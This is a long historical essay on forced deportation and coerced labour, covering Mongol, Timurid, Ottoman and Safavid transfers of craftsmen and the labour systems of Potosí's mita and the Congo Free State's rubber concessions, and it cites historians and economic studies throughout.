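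The army could treat these men as expendable because it could take more from the next city. After the fall of Samarkand, the Mongols raised levies there several times and exempted few people, and Juvayni blames this for the ruin of the district. Using men this way was wasteful in the long run even for the Mongols, who wanted taxes from the same places. Mahmud Yalavach, a Muslim minister who governed the region for them, later abolished compulsory service in the levies. Juvayni says that by about 1260 parts of the region were as prosperous as before the war.

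The sharpest contrast in treatment appears in a passage that *Captives of the Mongols (Ghazni and the Hindu Kush)*, a teaching page, gives students to study. Later in the campaign, Genghis Khan's son Ögedei separated the craftsmen of Ghazni, in what is now Afghanistan, from the other inhabitants and took them away. Meanwhile, Genghis Khan ordered the ordinary captives who filled his own camp to clean a large quantity of rice for the army. They finished within a week, and soldiers then killed all of them in a single night.

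### Why the Mongols wanted craftsmen

The Mongols were nomadic herders. They could make felt, carts, saddles and simple ironwork, but they had few of the specialists that cities produce, such as weavers of gold brocade, glassworkers or builders in stone. They also had to equip an empire. Muslim engineers, for example, later built siege engines for them in China.

Biran adds that people were scarcer than land on the steppe, so captives were valuable booty whatever their skills. The Mongols could put them to work, sell them in slave markets or, if they were important enough, hold them for ransom. Her later chapter *Forced Migrations and Slavery in the Mongol Empire (1206-1368)* (2021) argues that slaves played only a minor part in Mongol life before the conquests. As the empire grew, the Mongols came to treat people as a resource to share out among the imperial family and use where the empire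 needed them. This produced many degrees of dependence between freedom and full slavery.

The Mongols divided Samarkand's craftsmen among Genghis Khan's sons and relatives, so they were not choosing craftsmen only to fill gaps in their own skills. A prince wanted his share of the weavers for the same reason that he wanted his share of the horses and silver. This demand depended on rank and custom as well as need, so it could continue after the empire had all the cloth it could use.

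### The weavers of Herat

The best-documented group of deportees came from Herat. Tolui took the city in 1221 and killed the garrison, but spared the other inhabitants because they surrendered. The Mongols then sent the head of the weavers' guild and 1,000 weavers of gold brocade to Besh Baliq, according to *Visual Sources* (2023), a chapter on the art of the Mongol empire. Besh Baliq, the Uyghurs' summer capital, lay north of the Tian Shan mountains in what is now north-western China.

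Taking the head of the guild made sense because he could judge brocade, which Mongol officers could not easily do.

The weavers' departure probably saved their lives. After hearing that the Mongols had lost a battle elsewhere, the people still in Herat killed Tolui's deputies. A second Mongol army besieged the city for six months, massacred the inhabitants and searched the countryside for anyone who had escaped. The supposed 1.6 million deaths date from this second capture.

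At Besh Baliq the exiles wove gold and silk cloth for the Mongols. Persian speakers called the fabric *nasij*, and Europeans, who came to prize it, called it "Tartar cloth". One of the exiles, Izz al-Din Muqaddam, told Ögedei, by then Great Khan, that Herat's climate was better for textile work and that the treasury would get twice as much from him there each year. Ögedei let a group of the exiles go home.

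The weavers, whom the Mongols had spared for their craft, found a ruined city in a valley without working canals. Encyclopaedia Iranica credits them with the first attempt to restore the canals, in 1236, so they had to begin with irrigation work. In 1264–65 a Mongol ruler of Iran opened a royal workshop in Herat.

The colony of those who stayed at Besh Baliq probably moved to north China in 1283, according to Biran's *Culture and Cross-Cultural Contacts in the Chaghadaid Realm (1220-1370)*. That was 62 years after Herat surrendered, so most of those who moved must have been the children and grandchildren of the original captives.

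### Other colonies

North China already had similar settlements. The *Yuan shi*, the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty in China, describes one at Hongzhou, west of modern Beijing. It held more than 300 households of gold-brocade weavers from the west and another 300 of wool weavers from the Chinese city of Kaifeng. Ögedei put his minister Chinqai in charge and made the post hereditary. Most of the inhabitants of nearby Xunmalin came from Samarkand. The Persian historian Rashid al-Din, writing in the early fourteenth century, says they had planted gardens in the style of their old home.

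The Mongols also brought Chinese farmers and craftsmen, as well as European craftsmen, into Central Asia. The friar William of Rubruck, who travelled to Mongolia in 1253–54, asked after some German captives and learned that they were in a Central Asian town, digging for gold and making weapons.

Biran thinks the numbers of craftsmen taken, even if only supposed, suggest serious damage to local industries in Central Asia. The Mongols sent some craftsmen back, as they did at Herat, but far fewer than they had taken. Biran also points out that many educated people left the region voluntarily because Mongol rule offered them careers. This makes it harder to say how much of the decline came from deportation.

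By the later thirteenth century, rulers had less need to move craftsmen over long distances. *Visual Sources* finds little evidence of transfers by royal command after about 1260. The move from Besh Baliq in 1283, if it took place, was a late exception. Designs travelled with goods instead of with craftsmen. In 1268–69, a potter in the Iranian city of Kashan was already copying Chinese shapes and lotus flowers without leaving home.

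### Pay, rations and inheritance

Captive craftsmen worked under several arrangements. *The Circulation of Military Technology in the Mongolian Empire* (Allsen, 2002) summarises Rashid al-Din's description of two from the early days of the empire. Some bowyers, arrow-makers and swordsmiths belonged to particular cities, while others worked together in a *karkhana*, a workshop directly supervised by a Mongol court. All of them were paid, "at least in principle", through drafts, which were written orders on the revenue of a province. To collect, a craftsman needed a provincial official who was able and willing to honour the draft.

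Carpini's description is much bleaker. He reports that in Muslim lands the Mongols took the best craftsmen into their own service and took part of what the rest produced as tribute. Some workers got a small, weighed ration of bread and a little meat three times a week, but only craftsmen in the cities received even this.

*Textile Manufacturing Centres in Mongol Empire*, a study of the weaving colonies, by contrast emphasises that the Mongols gave captive artisans special protection because the aristocracy valued silk so highly. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a captor can protect weavers from soldiers and tax collectors and still feed them badly. But work that requires care is supposed to call for rewards, and the rations Carpini describes are hard to reconcile with that unless the weavers of the finest cloth lived better than the craftsmen he heard about. He doesn't record what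 each group made, so we can't tell from his account whether they did.

In China, the Mongol government registered craftsmen as artisan households. These households owed the state their labour, and in return received rations and an exemption from the labour service that other families had to perform, such as work on roads and dykes. Children inherited this status and had to follow the same trade as their parents.

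Hereditary service let the state preserve skills without capturing new craftsmen. Much of a brocade weaver's skill is tacit, but his children could learn it by growing up at the loom. His captivity passed to them, and a son had to weave even if he had no talent for it. The arrangement also protected the family, since it brought a valuable exemption from road work and gave officials a reason to keep the household alive.

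The Mongols often left the daily supervision of craftsmen to local men. Juvayni writes that they put a man named Abu Turab in charge of the craftsmen of Tus, near Nishapur. When people there killed the Mongol governor, Abu Turab slipped away and reported it to the nearest Mongol commander, who came back with 300 horsemen and put down the revolt.

### The workshops of Karakorum

Some of the deportees went to Mongolia. Genghis Khan founded Karakorum as his capital in 1220, and Ögedei began building it in 1235. Its craftsmen included smiths, potters and weavers, and came from as far apart as Tibet and Khwarazm. Ögedei sent some of them on to regional centres such as Yanjing, now Beijing.

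Most of what people believe about Karakorum comes from William of Rubruck, who spent several months there in 1254. He described a quarter of Muslim merchants with its markets, a quarter of Chinese craftsmen, Buddhist temples, mosques and a church. Later writers have taken his account as evidence that the city was cosmopolitan.

Archaeologists excavated part of the craftsmen's quarter at Karakorum in the early 2000s and confirmed that it was a major centre of production. Reichert (2025), in *The cosmopolitanism of Karakorum, capital of the Mongol empire in Mongolia*, reports deposits up to four metres deep, with houses and workshops for iron, silver, gold, glass and stone. The workshops depended on materials from far away. Cast-iron ingots probably came from China, and the glass came from at least two places, China and Central Asia. Residents also had easy access to imports, including glazed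 pottery, some of it from more than 2,000 kilometres away.

Reichert looked at the city's layout, food, religion and burials for signs that the different groups mixed, and found few, which is an important correction to the written accounts. The Great Khans had tastes and servants from all over Eurasia, but ordinary residents seem to have lived in separate communities. One would expect this if many of them had arrived as captives, in groups, and had not chosen their neighbours.

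Inscriptions support her reading only weakly. Of about 14 known from the city, ten are in Chinese alone, two are in Persian, and two are in both Mongolian and Chinese and probably came from the emperor. Reichert concludes that local groups kept their own languages. But the stones date from 1327 to about 1350, a century after the first deportations, and officials probably commissioned the ten Chinese ones, so they are poor evidence of how craftsmen talked to one another. Excavation can't show whether a smith was free to leave his forge, because the forge would look the same either way.

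The best evidence for that is still Rubruck, who had gone to Mongolia partly to look for European captives. In Karakorum he met Guillaume Boucher, a goldsmith from Paris whom the Mongols had captured in Hungary. The mother of Möngke, the reigning Great Khan, had insisted on having Boucher for herself. When she died, her youngest son inherited Boucher with the rest of her household, and Möngke learned of the goldsmith through him.

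Möngke gave Boucher 300 ingots of silver and fifty workmen to make a fountain for the palace, shaped like a silver tree that poured out four kinds of drink. An angel with a trumpet stood at the top. Boucher first tried to sound the trumpet with bellows, but they were too weak, so he hid a man under the tree to blow into a pipe. Möngke paid him 100 ingots when the fountain was finished. Boucher had a wife, an adopted son and a house where he entertained Rubruck, but he was still the property of the imperial family. When Rubruck set off for home, Boucher stayed behind and gave him a jewelled belt to take to the king of France.

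## Why did Timur, the Ottomans and the Safavids move whole communities of craftsmen?

Between the 1380s and the early 1600s, rulers in Samarkand, Istanbul and Isfahan built up their capitals by taking skilled people from other cities, often with their families. The Mongols had done much the same, but these later rulers had a wider mix of reasons. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Deportations* separates the reasons for removing people from one place from the reasons for settling them in another. A ruler might remove people to punish a revolt or to leave an invader nothing to live on, and he might settle them elsewhere to develop a city or guard a frontier. A single deportation could serve both kinds of purpose.

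### Timur's Samarkand

Timur, whom Europeans called Tamerlane, ruled from Samarkand between 1370 and 1405 and treated the people he conquered as booty. He sent nomads to guard his frontier and craftsmen to his capital. When he retook Tabriz, in north-western Iran, in 1386, he sent many of its scholars and craftsmen to Samarkand. His court historians wrote that at Delhi in 1398 he shared out the captured craftsmen among his princes and officers but kept the stonemasons for a mosque he wanted to build at home.

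Timur took Damascus in 1401. The historian Ibn Arabshah, quoted in Crafts of Syria's *Damascus*, wrote that Timur carried off the city's scholars, craftsmen and anyone else who excelled at an art. He names bow makers among them. Ibn Arabshah hated Timur, but he had good reason to know what happened, because Timur's army had carried him off from Damascus as a boy.

Ruy González de Clavijo, an envoy from the king of Castile, was in Samarkand from 8 September to 21 November 1404, according to TRC Leiden's *Ruy Gonzáles de Clavijo (d. 1412)*. His account, which appeared in English as *Embassy to Tamerlane, 1403-1406* (1928), describes silk weavers, glassmakers and bow makers whom Timur had brought from Damascus, and masons and silversmiths from Turkey. He heard that the newcomers numbered 150,000. The city had no room for them all, and many lived under trees and in caves outside it. Guards at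 the Oxus river let anyone cross towards Samarkand, but people going the other way needed a pass.

The figure of 150,000 is hearsay, reported by a guest whom Timur wanted to impress. The guards at the river crossing are better evidence, because Timur would not have needed them if his captives had been content to stay.

Timur died in February 1405, and his heirs fought over the succession. Many of the people he had moved, including Kurds and Tatar nomads, deserted and went home. In 1411 his grandson Ulugh Beg, who governed Samarkand, decreed that Muslim captives, but not Christian ones, could return to their own countries. Encyclopaedia Iranica does not record how many craftsmen left. But the decree suggests that some had not been free to leave and still wanted to, ten years after the fall of Damascus and 25 years after the removals from Tabriz.

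### Filling Constantinople

The Ottomans called resettlement by decree *sürgün*. Demirtaş (2022), in *İstanbul'a Zafer Hediyesi*, defines it as forcing a person or a community to leave and live somewhere else, for a time or for life. The state could use it as a punishment, but also used it to settle people where it wanted them.

Mehmed II badly needed people after he took Constantinople (now Istanbul) in 1453. *Fatih Sultan Mehmed Tarafından İstanbul'un Yeniden İnşaası* (İnalcık, 1988) calls the city "dead" even before the siege. Perhaps 50,000 to 60,000 people still lived there, and the Ottoman army killed or captured most of them.

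Mehmed first offered anyone who came to Istanbul whatever empty house they chose, to keep. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Population of Istanbul from the Conquest* reports that people came, saw the state of the city and went home. Rich merchants, whom the sultan wanted most, were comfortable where they were and mostly didn't come. Mehmed then went to Bursa, punished the officials who had failed to persuade its townspeople, and ordered every province to send households, both rich and poor.

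Force alone did not keep the settlers there. In the surviving part of a 1455 census, clerks recorded 484 settlers and marked 182 as present, 158 as gone and 25 as dead. Of the 908 houses they listed, 346 were empty. Later the government began to charge rent for houses it had given away, and more settlers left in anger. The sultan restored the settlers' ownership, then brought the rent back once the city was doing better.

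Mehmed also hired men from his own share of the prisoners to rebuild the city. He gave them houses and paid them six *akçe* (small silver coins) a day, a high wage for the time, so that they could support themselves and earn their ransom. He gave less choice to the farmers he captured in Serbia and the Peloponnese, whom he sent to villages around the city to grow its food.

Over the next twenty years he took merchants and craftsmen from conquered towns, including Amasra and Trabzon on the Black Sea and Konya and Aksaray in Anatolia. A count in 1477 recorded 16,324 households and 3,927 shops in Istanbul and in Galata, across the harbour. That probably means about 100,000 people lived inside the walls, although some scholars' estimates from the same count are much lower and others much higher.

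By that measure the policy worked, but no one can say how much of the growth came from force, because a rebuilt capital attracts people anyway. After 1492 thousands of Jews arrived from Spain and Portugal without any order from the sultan. The rulers they fled had already left them without an alternative, so the Ottomans only had to let them in.

### Tabriz, 1514

Mehmed's grandson Selim I used *sürgün* against his rival Shah Ismail, the first Safavid ruler of Iran. He defeated Ismail at Chaldiran in August 1514 and entered Ismail's capital, Tabriz, two weeks later. He stayed only eight or nine days because his troops insisted on going home. Before he left, he ordered scholars, craftsmen, merchants and rich men to Istanbul with their households and goods.

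Ottoman chroniclers disagree about how many people Selim took. Demirtaş found estimates ranging from 200 to 1,000 households, or roughly 1,000 to 5,000 people. One chronicler, Sadeddin, wrote of about a thousand craftsmen and notables. His grandfather Hafiz Mehmed, a famous reciter of the Quran, was among the people Selim took.

A palace register from the spring of 1515 is better evidence of who they were. It lists physicians, goldsmiths, swordsmiths, needle-makers, painters, bakers and weavers of gold thread. Many received a daily stipend: a fiddle player got 25 *akçe*, a singer 20 and Hafiz Mehmed 45. The rich men on the list generally got no stipend, presumably because they could support themselves.

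Some of these people were moving for the second time. Ismail had earlier brought craftsmen and merchants from Khurasan to Tabriz, and Selim now took them to Istanbul. Badi al-Zaman, a descendant of Timur who had lost his throne at Herat, went with them. Selim gave him a thousand *akçe* a day, and he died of plague in 1517.

Demirtaş argues that Selim wanted to deprive his enemy of skilled people as well as to enrich Istanbul. This is plausible because Selim was abandoning Tabriz, and any swordsmith he left there would soon be working for Ismail again. The victors of 1945 had a similar worry about German scientists. Demirtaş also gives an earlier example from Anatolia, where a Seljuk sultan moved Christian farmers from the Menderes valley to his own land in 1196, so their harvests went to him instead of Byzantium.

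But Selim seems to have taken these people mainly because a splendid capital needed them, not to disarm Iran, though the harm to Ismail made the choice easier. The register includes swordsmiths, but also embroiderers, basket-makers and musicians, who would have been little use to the shah in a war.

### Cairo, 1517

Three years later Selim conquered Egypt and ended Mamluk rule. The chronicler Ibn Iyas, who lived in Cairo and disliked the Ottomans, recorded what he saw and heard. *Personnes déplacées* (Wiet, 1959) reconstructs the deportations from his account.

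In April 1517 Selim's ministers summoned judges, officials, merchants and tradesmen to a college built by the Mamluk sultan al-Ghawri, and drew up lists of people to send to Istanbul. Each person listed had to name a guarantor before leaving the room, and the Ottomans threatened to flog one guarantor when the person he had vouched for failed to appear. Soldiers searched the homes of people who claimed to be ill, but the soldiers also took bribes.

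The first convoy left on 9 May, carrying Jewish families and teams of Muslim and Christian masons, carpenters, marble workers, pavers and smiths. People in Cairo understood that the craftsmen were to build a college in Istanbul in the style of al-Ghawri's. Selim had already stripped the marble from the halls of Cairo's citadel and crated it for the same voyage.

The Ottomans handled unskilled work in the same city differently. On 12 July, police at the gates seized everyone who passed, including men whose dress showed them to be magistrates, and roped them together. The police made these captives drag heavy cannon from the citadel to the river port and whipped those who slackened. This work needed mainly effort, and the Ottomans neither chose people carefully for it nor kept them for long. They put the masons and marble workers, whose work needed care, on a list and sent them to the capital.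 Ibn Iyas says little about how the Ottomans treated these craftsmen at work, so the contrast is clearer in how the Ottomans chose people than in how they rewarded them.

Ibn Iyas put the number of deportees at 1,800 but admitted that some people thought this too high. One ship sank with about 400 people aboard. If both figures were right, more than a fifth of the deportees drowned before they reached Turkey. Letters that arrived in September 1518 reported many more deaths, and Ibn Iyas tentatively estimated that 80 people had died of plague.

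The craftsmen were the first to go home. By July 1519 they had built Sultan Selim a mosque and a bath. They told him they had left families in Egypt and, with his building finished, had no more work. Selim let them go and gave each man a pass. Officials and notables waited longer, and some escaped in 1520. Selim's son Suleiman allowed a general return in April 1521, and reportedly threatened to hang anyone who was slow to leave Istanbul. He did not let the Mamluk soldiers or several senior officials return, as they might have caused him trouble in Egypt.

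For the builders, the period of dependence lasted about two years, the length of one project. The Ottomans had less use for the work of other captives, but thought them dangerous and kept them longer.

### The Armenians of Julfa

Julfa was an Armenian town on the river Aras, near the regions that produced Iran's raw silk. An English traveller who passed through in 1600 estimated that it had 10,000 people in 2,000 houses. Its merchants sold silk to Europeans in the Ottoman cities of Aleppo and Bursa, and by the end of the century they had contacts in Venice.

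Shah Abbas I, Ismail's great-grandson, went to war with the Ottomans in 1603 to recover land he had given up. According to *Caucasian Elites and Early Modern State-building in Safavid Iran*, the leading men of Julfa gave him the keys to their town and entertained him for three days. A year later an Ottoman army advanced and Abbas had to retreat. He burned the crops, demolished Julfa and the other towns on his path, and drove their inhabitants across the Aras into Iran.

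According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Julfa i. Safavid Period*, the deportation took place in October and November 1604 and affected more than 400,000 people. The encyclopaedia's article on deportations gives a far lower figure of perhaps 75,000 Armenians. Neither article gives a number for the dead. Soldiers drove people across the river and over mountains in cold rain, and the Armenian chronicler Arakel of Tabriz describes many drowning on the way. In the spring Abbas moved the survivors again, sending most of them to the silk provinces on the Caspian and to farmland in central and southern Iran. Five hundred families went to Shiraz, mainly to grow vines.

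The people of Julfa had a much easier journey. Abbas gave them three days' notice, let them take their movable wealth, provided transport and housed them in Tabriz for the winter. In 1605 they began to build New Julfa on royal land across the river from Isfahan, his capital. He also brought craftsmen from Yerevan and other Armenian cities to Isfahan itself. According to *The Architecture of New Julfa*, he wanted to use the Armenians' skill in trade, crafts and building to make Isfahan a great commercial and cultural centre.

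New Julfa had an elected Armenian mayor, its own courts for civil disputes and, by 1619, ten churches. That year Abbas granted the settlers the land they lived on. He also made silk exports a royal monopoly and gave the Armenians the right to carry the silk to Europe, playing them off against the English East India Company. When Muslim clerics complained that he favoured Christians, he answered, according to Arakel, that he had gone to all this trouble "not for their benefit, but for ours".

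Silk mattered far more to Shah Abbas than the taxes the settlers paid as Christians. New Julfa's poll tax was only 180 tomans a year in his reign. Later in the century, the English physician John Fryer heard of merchants there worth 100,000 tomans each.

Abbas had at least two motives. One was defence, and emptying the country worked, because the Ottoman army found nothing to eat and had to withdraw to Van for the winter. Removing peasants served that purpose as well as removing silk merchants. But the three days' notice, the transport and the royal land make sense only if Abbas also wanted the merchants' trade, and wanted it near Isfahan, where their profits would come back to Iran.

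### Why move families and congregations?

Moving a captive's family with him gave him a reason to stay. The masons from Cairo asked to go home because their families were there, and Selim had no further use for them. If he had wanted to keep them for life, he would have done better to bring their wives and children, as he did with the craftsmen of Tabriz. When he let a few Egyptian exiles visit Cairo to settle their affairs, he made each of them leave a guarantor in Istanbul. Even Khairbak, Selim's governor of Egypt, had a son living in Istanbul as a hostage.

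The Julfa merchants' skill also depended largely on their community. A merchant house sent agents to India, Russia or Italy for years at a time with other people's money, and nobody in Isfahan could watch them there. Each agent got 25 to 30 percent of the profit, and his family had to vouch for him before he left. If Abbas had scattered the merchants among many Iranian towns, they would still have known the silk trade but lost the relatives who vouched for them. By moving the whole town, he got a trading network that supervised itself. He also kept the parents, wives and property of men who travelled freely to Europe within his reach, though Encyclopaedia Iranica doesn't say he planned this.

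Shah Abbas also had to supervise less at home because he relied on headmen. New Julfa had twenty wards, each under a member of a leading family who collected its taxes and answered for them. The family that had run the old town supplied the new one's first four mayors. Timur's officers would have needed many clerks to manage craftsmen from a dozen countries as closely.

Churches may also have helped to keep deportees from leaving. In 1614 Abbas ordered workmen to take apart the cathedral of Etchmiadzin, the centre of the Armenian Church, and use its stones for a new cathedral in Isfahan. Fifteen large stones and the relics of a saint had arrived when the merchant Khwaja Nazar persuaded him to stop. The official plan was for a church that Armenians and Catholics could share, but dismantling Etchmiadzin would also have left the deportees with less to go home to.

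Keeping a community together had risks, because people who trust one another can plot together. Tigranes of Armenia filled a new capital with the inhabitants of twelve Greek cities. When a Roman army attacked it in 69 BC, some of the settlers apparently helped the Romans, who then let the Greeks go home. Shapur II, who ruled Iran in the fourth century, mixed communities in one of his cities. According to a Christian text, he settled captives from different regions there with thirty families from each city of his empire, to make it harder for the captives to escape. Textile workers were useful to him even among strangers, but a network of long-distance merchants would not have been useful once it was broken up.

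The privileges of New Julfa lasted only as long as the shahs chose to honour them. For sixty years the arrangement suited both sides. The Italian traveller Pietro Della Valle thought that the merchants and the king could not do without each other. Trade grew after Abbas died in 1629 and the silk monopoly weakened, because the merchants could now buy directly from the growers at lower prices. New Julfa reached about 30,000 people by the 1670s, after the government moved Isfahan's Armenian craftsmen there in response to complaints from their Muslim neighbours.

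From the late 1660s, the shahs taxed the Armenian merchants heavily, restricted their trade and enforced a rule that any Armenian who converted to Islam would inherit all his relatives' property. The merchants, who had trading partners on three continents, began to move their money and then their families abroad. Afghan invaders took Isfahan in 1722 and demanded huge supplies of clothing. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Julfa ii. The 18th and the 19th Century* reports that the invaders also abducted 62 girls, after which hundreds of families fled by night. A potter or weaver in Isfahan, without money or contacts abroad, would have found it harder to leave.

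### What the stripped cities lost

Deported craftsmen take their tacit knowledge with them, but their removal does not always explain a city's later decline. In Cairo's case, the historian al-Jabarti, writing almost three centuries after the deportations, said that Selim took craftsmen whose trades did not exist in Turkey, and that some fifty crafts vanished from Egypt as a result. Wiet rejects the story. Ibn Iyas, who was there, also wrote that about fifty crafts had disappeared, but he said this was because the craftsmen had no work. Many of the deported craftsmen were also home within about two years.

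Cairo had lost the Mamluk court, and with it the customers for its most expensive goods, so the conquest may have done more damage by removing buyers than by removing craftsmen. The deportations may still have done some harm, since a small trade can die if it loses its two or three masters, even briefly. Egypt certainly kept some of its skills, since a later sultan, Murad III, ordered its governor to send him eleven master carpet-makers.

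Armenia's losses are much harder to doubt. Culture of Iran's *Armenians in Iran* reports that Arakel and other Armenian historians saw the deportations and the war as a catastrophe that left Armenians a minority in most of their historic land. It contrasts their view with that of seventeenth-century European writers, who praised Abbas as a benefactor who had made the Armenians rich. The Europeans had mostly met the merchants of New Julfa, while Arakel was also writing about the villages.

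The silk merchants never rebuilt the old town. Its cemetery of thousands of carved gravestones survived Abbas and stood for almost four more centuries, until Azerbaijan's army destroyed it between 1998 and 2005.

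## How were workers treated when they were easy to replace?

Most people whom captors forced to work had no rare skill, and captors often worked them to death. This happened in the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and in the rubber forests of the Congo Free State. In both places, the captors' income depended on local labourers for as long as the business lasted, which was more than two centuries at Potosí.

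### The draft for Potosí

The Spanish began mining at Potosí in 1545. At first Andean workers smelted the ore in their own furnaces and largely controlled the trade. By the 1560s the rich ore was running out, and epidemics had killed so many people that wages had risen. Francisco de Toledo, viceroy of Peru from 1569 to 1581, introduced mercury refining and a rotating labour draft called the mita ("turn"), a name the Incas had used for their own labour duty.

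The draft began in 1573 and required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to Potosí or to the mercury mine at Huancavelica, according to *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010). Potosí's share was about 14,000 men a year, aged 18 to 50. Each served for a year, and some travelled as much as 1,000 kilometres. In theory they worked one week and rested for two.

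Alfonso Messia, a Spaniard quoted in Gil Montero's *Free and Unfree Labour in the Colonial Andes* (2011), twice met the contingent from Chucuito, on Lake Titicaca, during its two-month journey. About 2,200 men left Chucuito each year with their wives and children, some 7,000 people in all, and llamas carried their food. Only about 2,000 people came back. Messia wrote that some of the others had died and some had stayed because they had no animals left for the journey, but he didn't say how many had died.

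At the mine, carriers climbed ladders with 45-kilogram sacks of ore. Their quota was 25 sacks a day, or more than a tonne. Rodrigo de Loaisa, a priest at Potosí, wrote in 1586 that if twenty healthy men went in on a Monday, half might come out crippled at the end of the week.

The government set the drafted men's wages below what hired men earned. Almost 90 percent of that income went to tribute, a tax every Andean man of working age owed, as Gil Montero and Zagalsky (2016) explain in *Colonial Organization of Mine Labour in Charcas (Present-Day Bolivia) and Its Consequences*. The men also had to help pay the salaries of royal officials and buy their own candles for the mine. They survived because their villages supported them, their wives worked in the city's markets, and they hired themselves out in the weeks meant for rest.

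The villages also had to meet their quota of workers. If a local leader couldn't find enough men, he had to pay the mine owner enough silver to hire substitutes, but the owner often kept the silver and hired nobody.

### Who carried the ore and who refined it

Fenoaltea's theory predicts force for hauling and rewards for work that needs care. A 1603 description of Potosí fits this fairly well. It lists 4,000 drafted men and 600 *mingas*, or hired workers, in the mines, and 600 drafted men and 4,000 mingas in the mills, where refiners mixed powdered ore with mercury. Gil Montero concludes that the drafted men carried ore and loaded the machinery, and hired men did the rest.

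The division between skilled hired miners and unskilled drafted ones can't have been quite so neat. If the drafted men in the mines only carried, there would have been almost seven carriers for every man who cut ore. Bigelow (2023) points out in *Knowledge Production and Forced Labor* that the Crown set wages for drafted pick-men and refiners as well as carriers. She rejects the usual view that hired miners were skilled and drafted miners were not, because people often moved between the two groups.

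The wages are harder to reconcile with Fenoaltea. In the seventeenth century a drafted pick-man earned 3 pesos a week and a hired one about 10. But most hired workers, or mingas, earned between 9 and 14 pesos whether they cut ore or carried it. If owners had paid well mainly to get careful work, hired carriers should have earned much less than hired pick-men. Pay seems to have depended more on whether a man could refuse the job, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict.

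Some of the mingas were themselves drafted men. Barragán Romano (2016), in *Dynamics of Continuity and Change*, found sources, especially for the eighteenth century, indicating that owners recruited them when they were off duty. The count of 1603 is consistent with this. It gives about 5,100 drafted men in the whole city, close to a third of 14,000, so it probably includes only those on duty that week. A man could therefore haul ore under the draft one week and do the same work the next week for three times the money.

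Bigelow also cites reports, one of them from about 1585, that drafted men produced 30 to 50 percent more than hired men. Fenoaltea's theory would explain the difference if these men were carriers with a quota to meet, but the reports would be evidence against it if they were refiners. The figure covers drafted men in general, so it can't show whether the theory is right.

Hired workers were not always free either. Owners of mines without a draft offered higher wages and let workers dig for themselves at weekends, but they also seized people who lived nearby, held workers' wives and chased runaways. Toledo's mining laws allowed owners to force people living near a mine to work in it. The Spanish called this "hunting". Like the ironmasters of Maryland and Virginia, these owners combined force with good pay.

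### The draft boundary as a natural experiment

Dell used the boundary of the draft area to measure how the mita affected the communities that supplied the men. Every community inside the boundary sent the same share of its men, while those outside sent none. Officials drew the boundary based on distance from the mines and altitude, because they believed that only highlanders could survive hard labour at over 4,000 metres.

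Dell compared drafted and exempt districts only along the stretch of the boundary that cuts across the mountains in southern Peru. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where climate and population also change, so a comparison along its whole length would mislead. On the stretch Dell studied, the land on both sides has the same average altitude, and similar proportions of people speak an indigenous language. In 1572, just before the draft, Spanish inspectors had also set similar tribute rates on both sides, based on what they thought people could pay.

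Her method is called regression discontinuity. In simplified form, she estimated

outcome = α + γ × *mita* + *f*(location) + controls + error

where *mita* is 1 for a district inside the draft area and 0 for one outside it. The function *f*(location) is a smooth curve that absorbs gradual changes across the map, such as a slow rise in wealth towards a city. The number of interest is γ, the sudden jump at the boundary.

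Dell estimates that households in the former draft area consumed about 25 percent less in 2001 than they would have without the mita. Among schoolchildren aged six to nine, stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common, in a region where 40 percent of children were stunted.

The draft had ended almost 200 years earlier, and Dell explains its lasting effect by differences in land ownership. The Spanish kept large estates out of the draft area because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside the area, landowners shielded their labourers from the state and later used their political connections to get roads built. Inside it, villages held their land in common until the Peruvian government abolished that system without giving peasants secure titles, and many of them lost their land.

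The consumption result depends partly on the choice of *f*. When Dell lets the curve vary freely with both latitude and longitude, the estimated loss is about as large but too imprecise to rule out zero. The household survey covered only about a quarter of the districts. The stunting result is firmer because it comes from a census of schoolchildren that included more than 100,000 living within 50 kilometres of the line.

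Migration is a bigger problem for the interpretation. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, applied a similar method to surnames and found 47 percent fewer in the former draft districts, as we would expect if many families had left and few outsiders had moved in. Dell cites parish reports from 1689 which suggest that people moved from drafted districts to exempt ones. If the strongest or most skilled were the most likely to flee, and their descendants kept some of that advantage, part of today's gap reflects who left. The draft would still have caused the gap, but less of it would come from what happened to the villages afterwards.

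Many people on the exempt side were also coerced, because they lived on estates whose owners controlled their labour. The 25 percent is therefore the difference between two colonial labour systems, and the harm compared with freedom may have been larger.

### Rubber in the Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. The invention of the air-filled tyre created a huge demand for rubber, and rubber vines grew wild in the Congo's forests. In 1892 Leopold granted two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two northern river basins. The state took 2 percent of their profits, and Leopold was a majority shareholder in both.

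*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies got the rubber. One or two European agents ran each collection post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. The vines became harder to find as men tapped them out, and in one area men spent about ten days of every fourteen in the forest. The villages also had to feed the post.

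Each post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with simpler guns lived in the villages. The companies recruited the sentries from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence. If a man fell short of his quota, sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage until he delivered, or kill him. They also imprisoned chiefs, including 44 around a single post in July 1902. To keep sentries from wasting ammunition, the companies demanded a severed human hand for every bullet fired.

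Dried rubber was as easy to weigh as baskets of ore were to count, so force could get a lot of it. But the vines were delicate, and nobody could tell from the weight whether the collector had damaged the plant. By 1905 the two companies had nearly exhausted the supply. Men who had to meet a quota or see their wives taken hostage had no reason to spare a vine for the following year. Lowes and Montero do not measure how much of the damage came from haste, however.

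Nobody knows how many people died. Lowes and Montero give the best-known estimate, 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, or about half the population. Other published estimates of the loss range from about 1 million to 15 million. They differ mainly because there was no reliable census before the 1920s, so each depends on a guess about the original population. If about 10 million people were left at the end, an original population of 20 million implies a loss of 10 million, but one of 12 million implies a loss of only 2 million.

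Some estimates count deaths, while others count the fall in population, which includes people who fled and children who were never born. Sleeping sickness killed many people, and it spread more easily because men in the forest could not tend their fields and their families went hungry. Historians have to decide how many of those deaths to attribute to the rubber system. The figure of 10 million also covers forty years, while Abir and Anversoise operated for only fourteen.

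### What the concessions left behind

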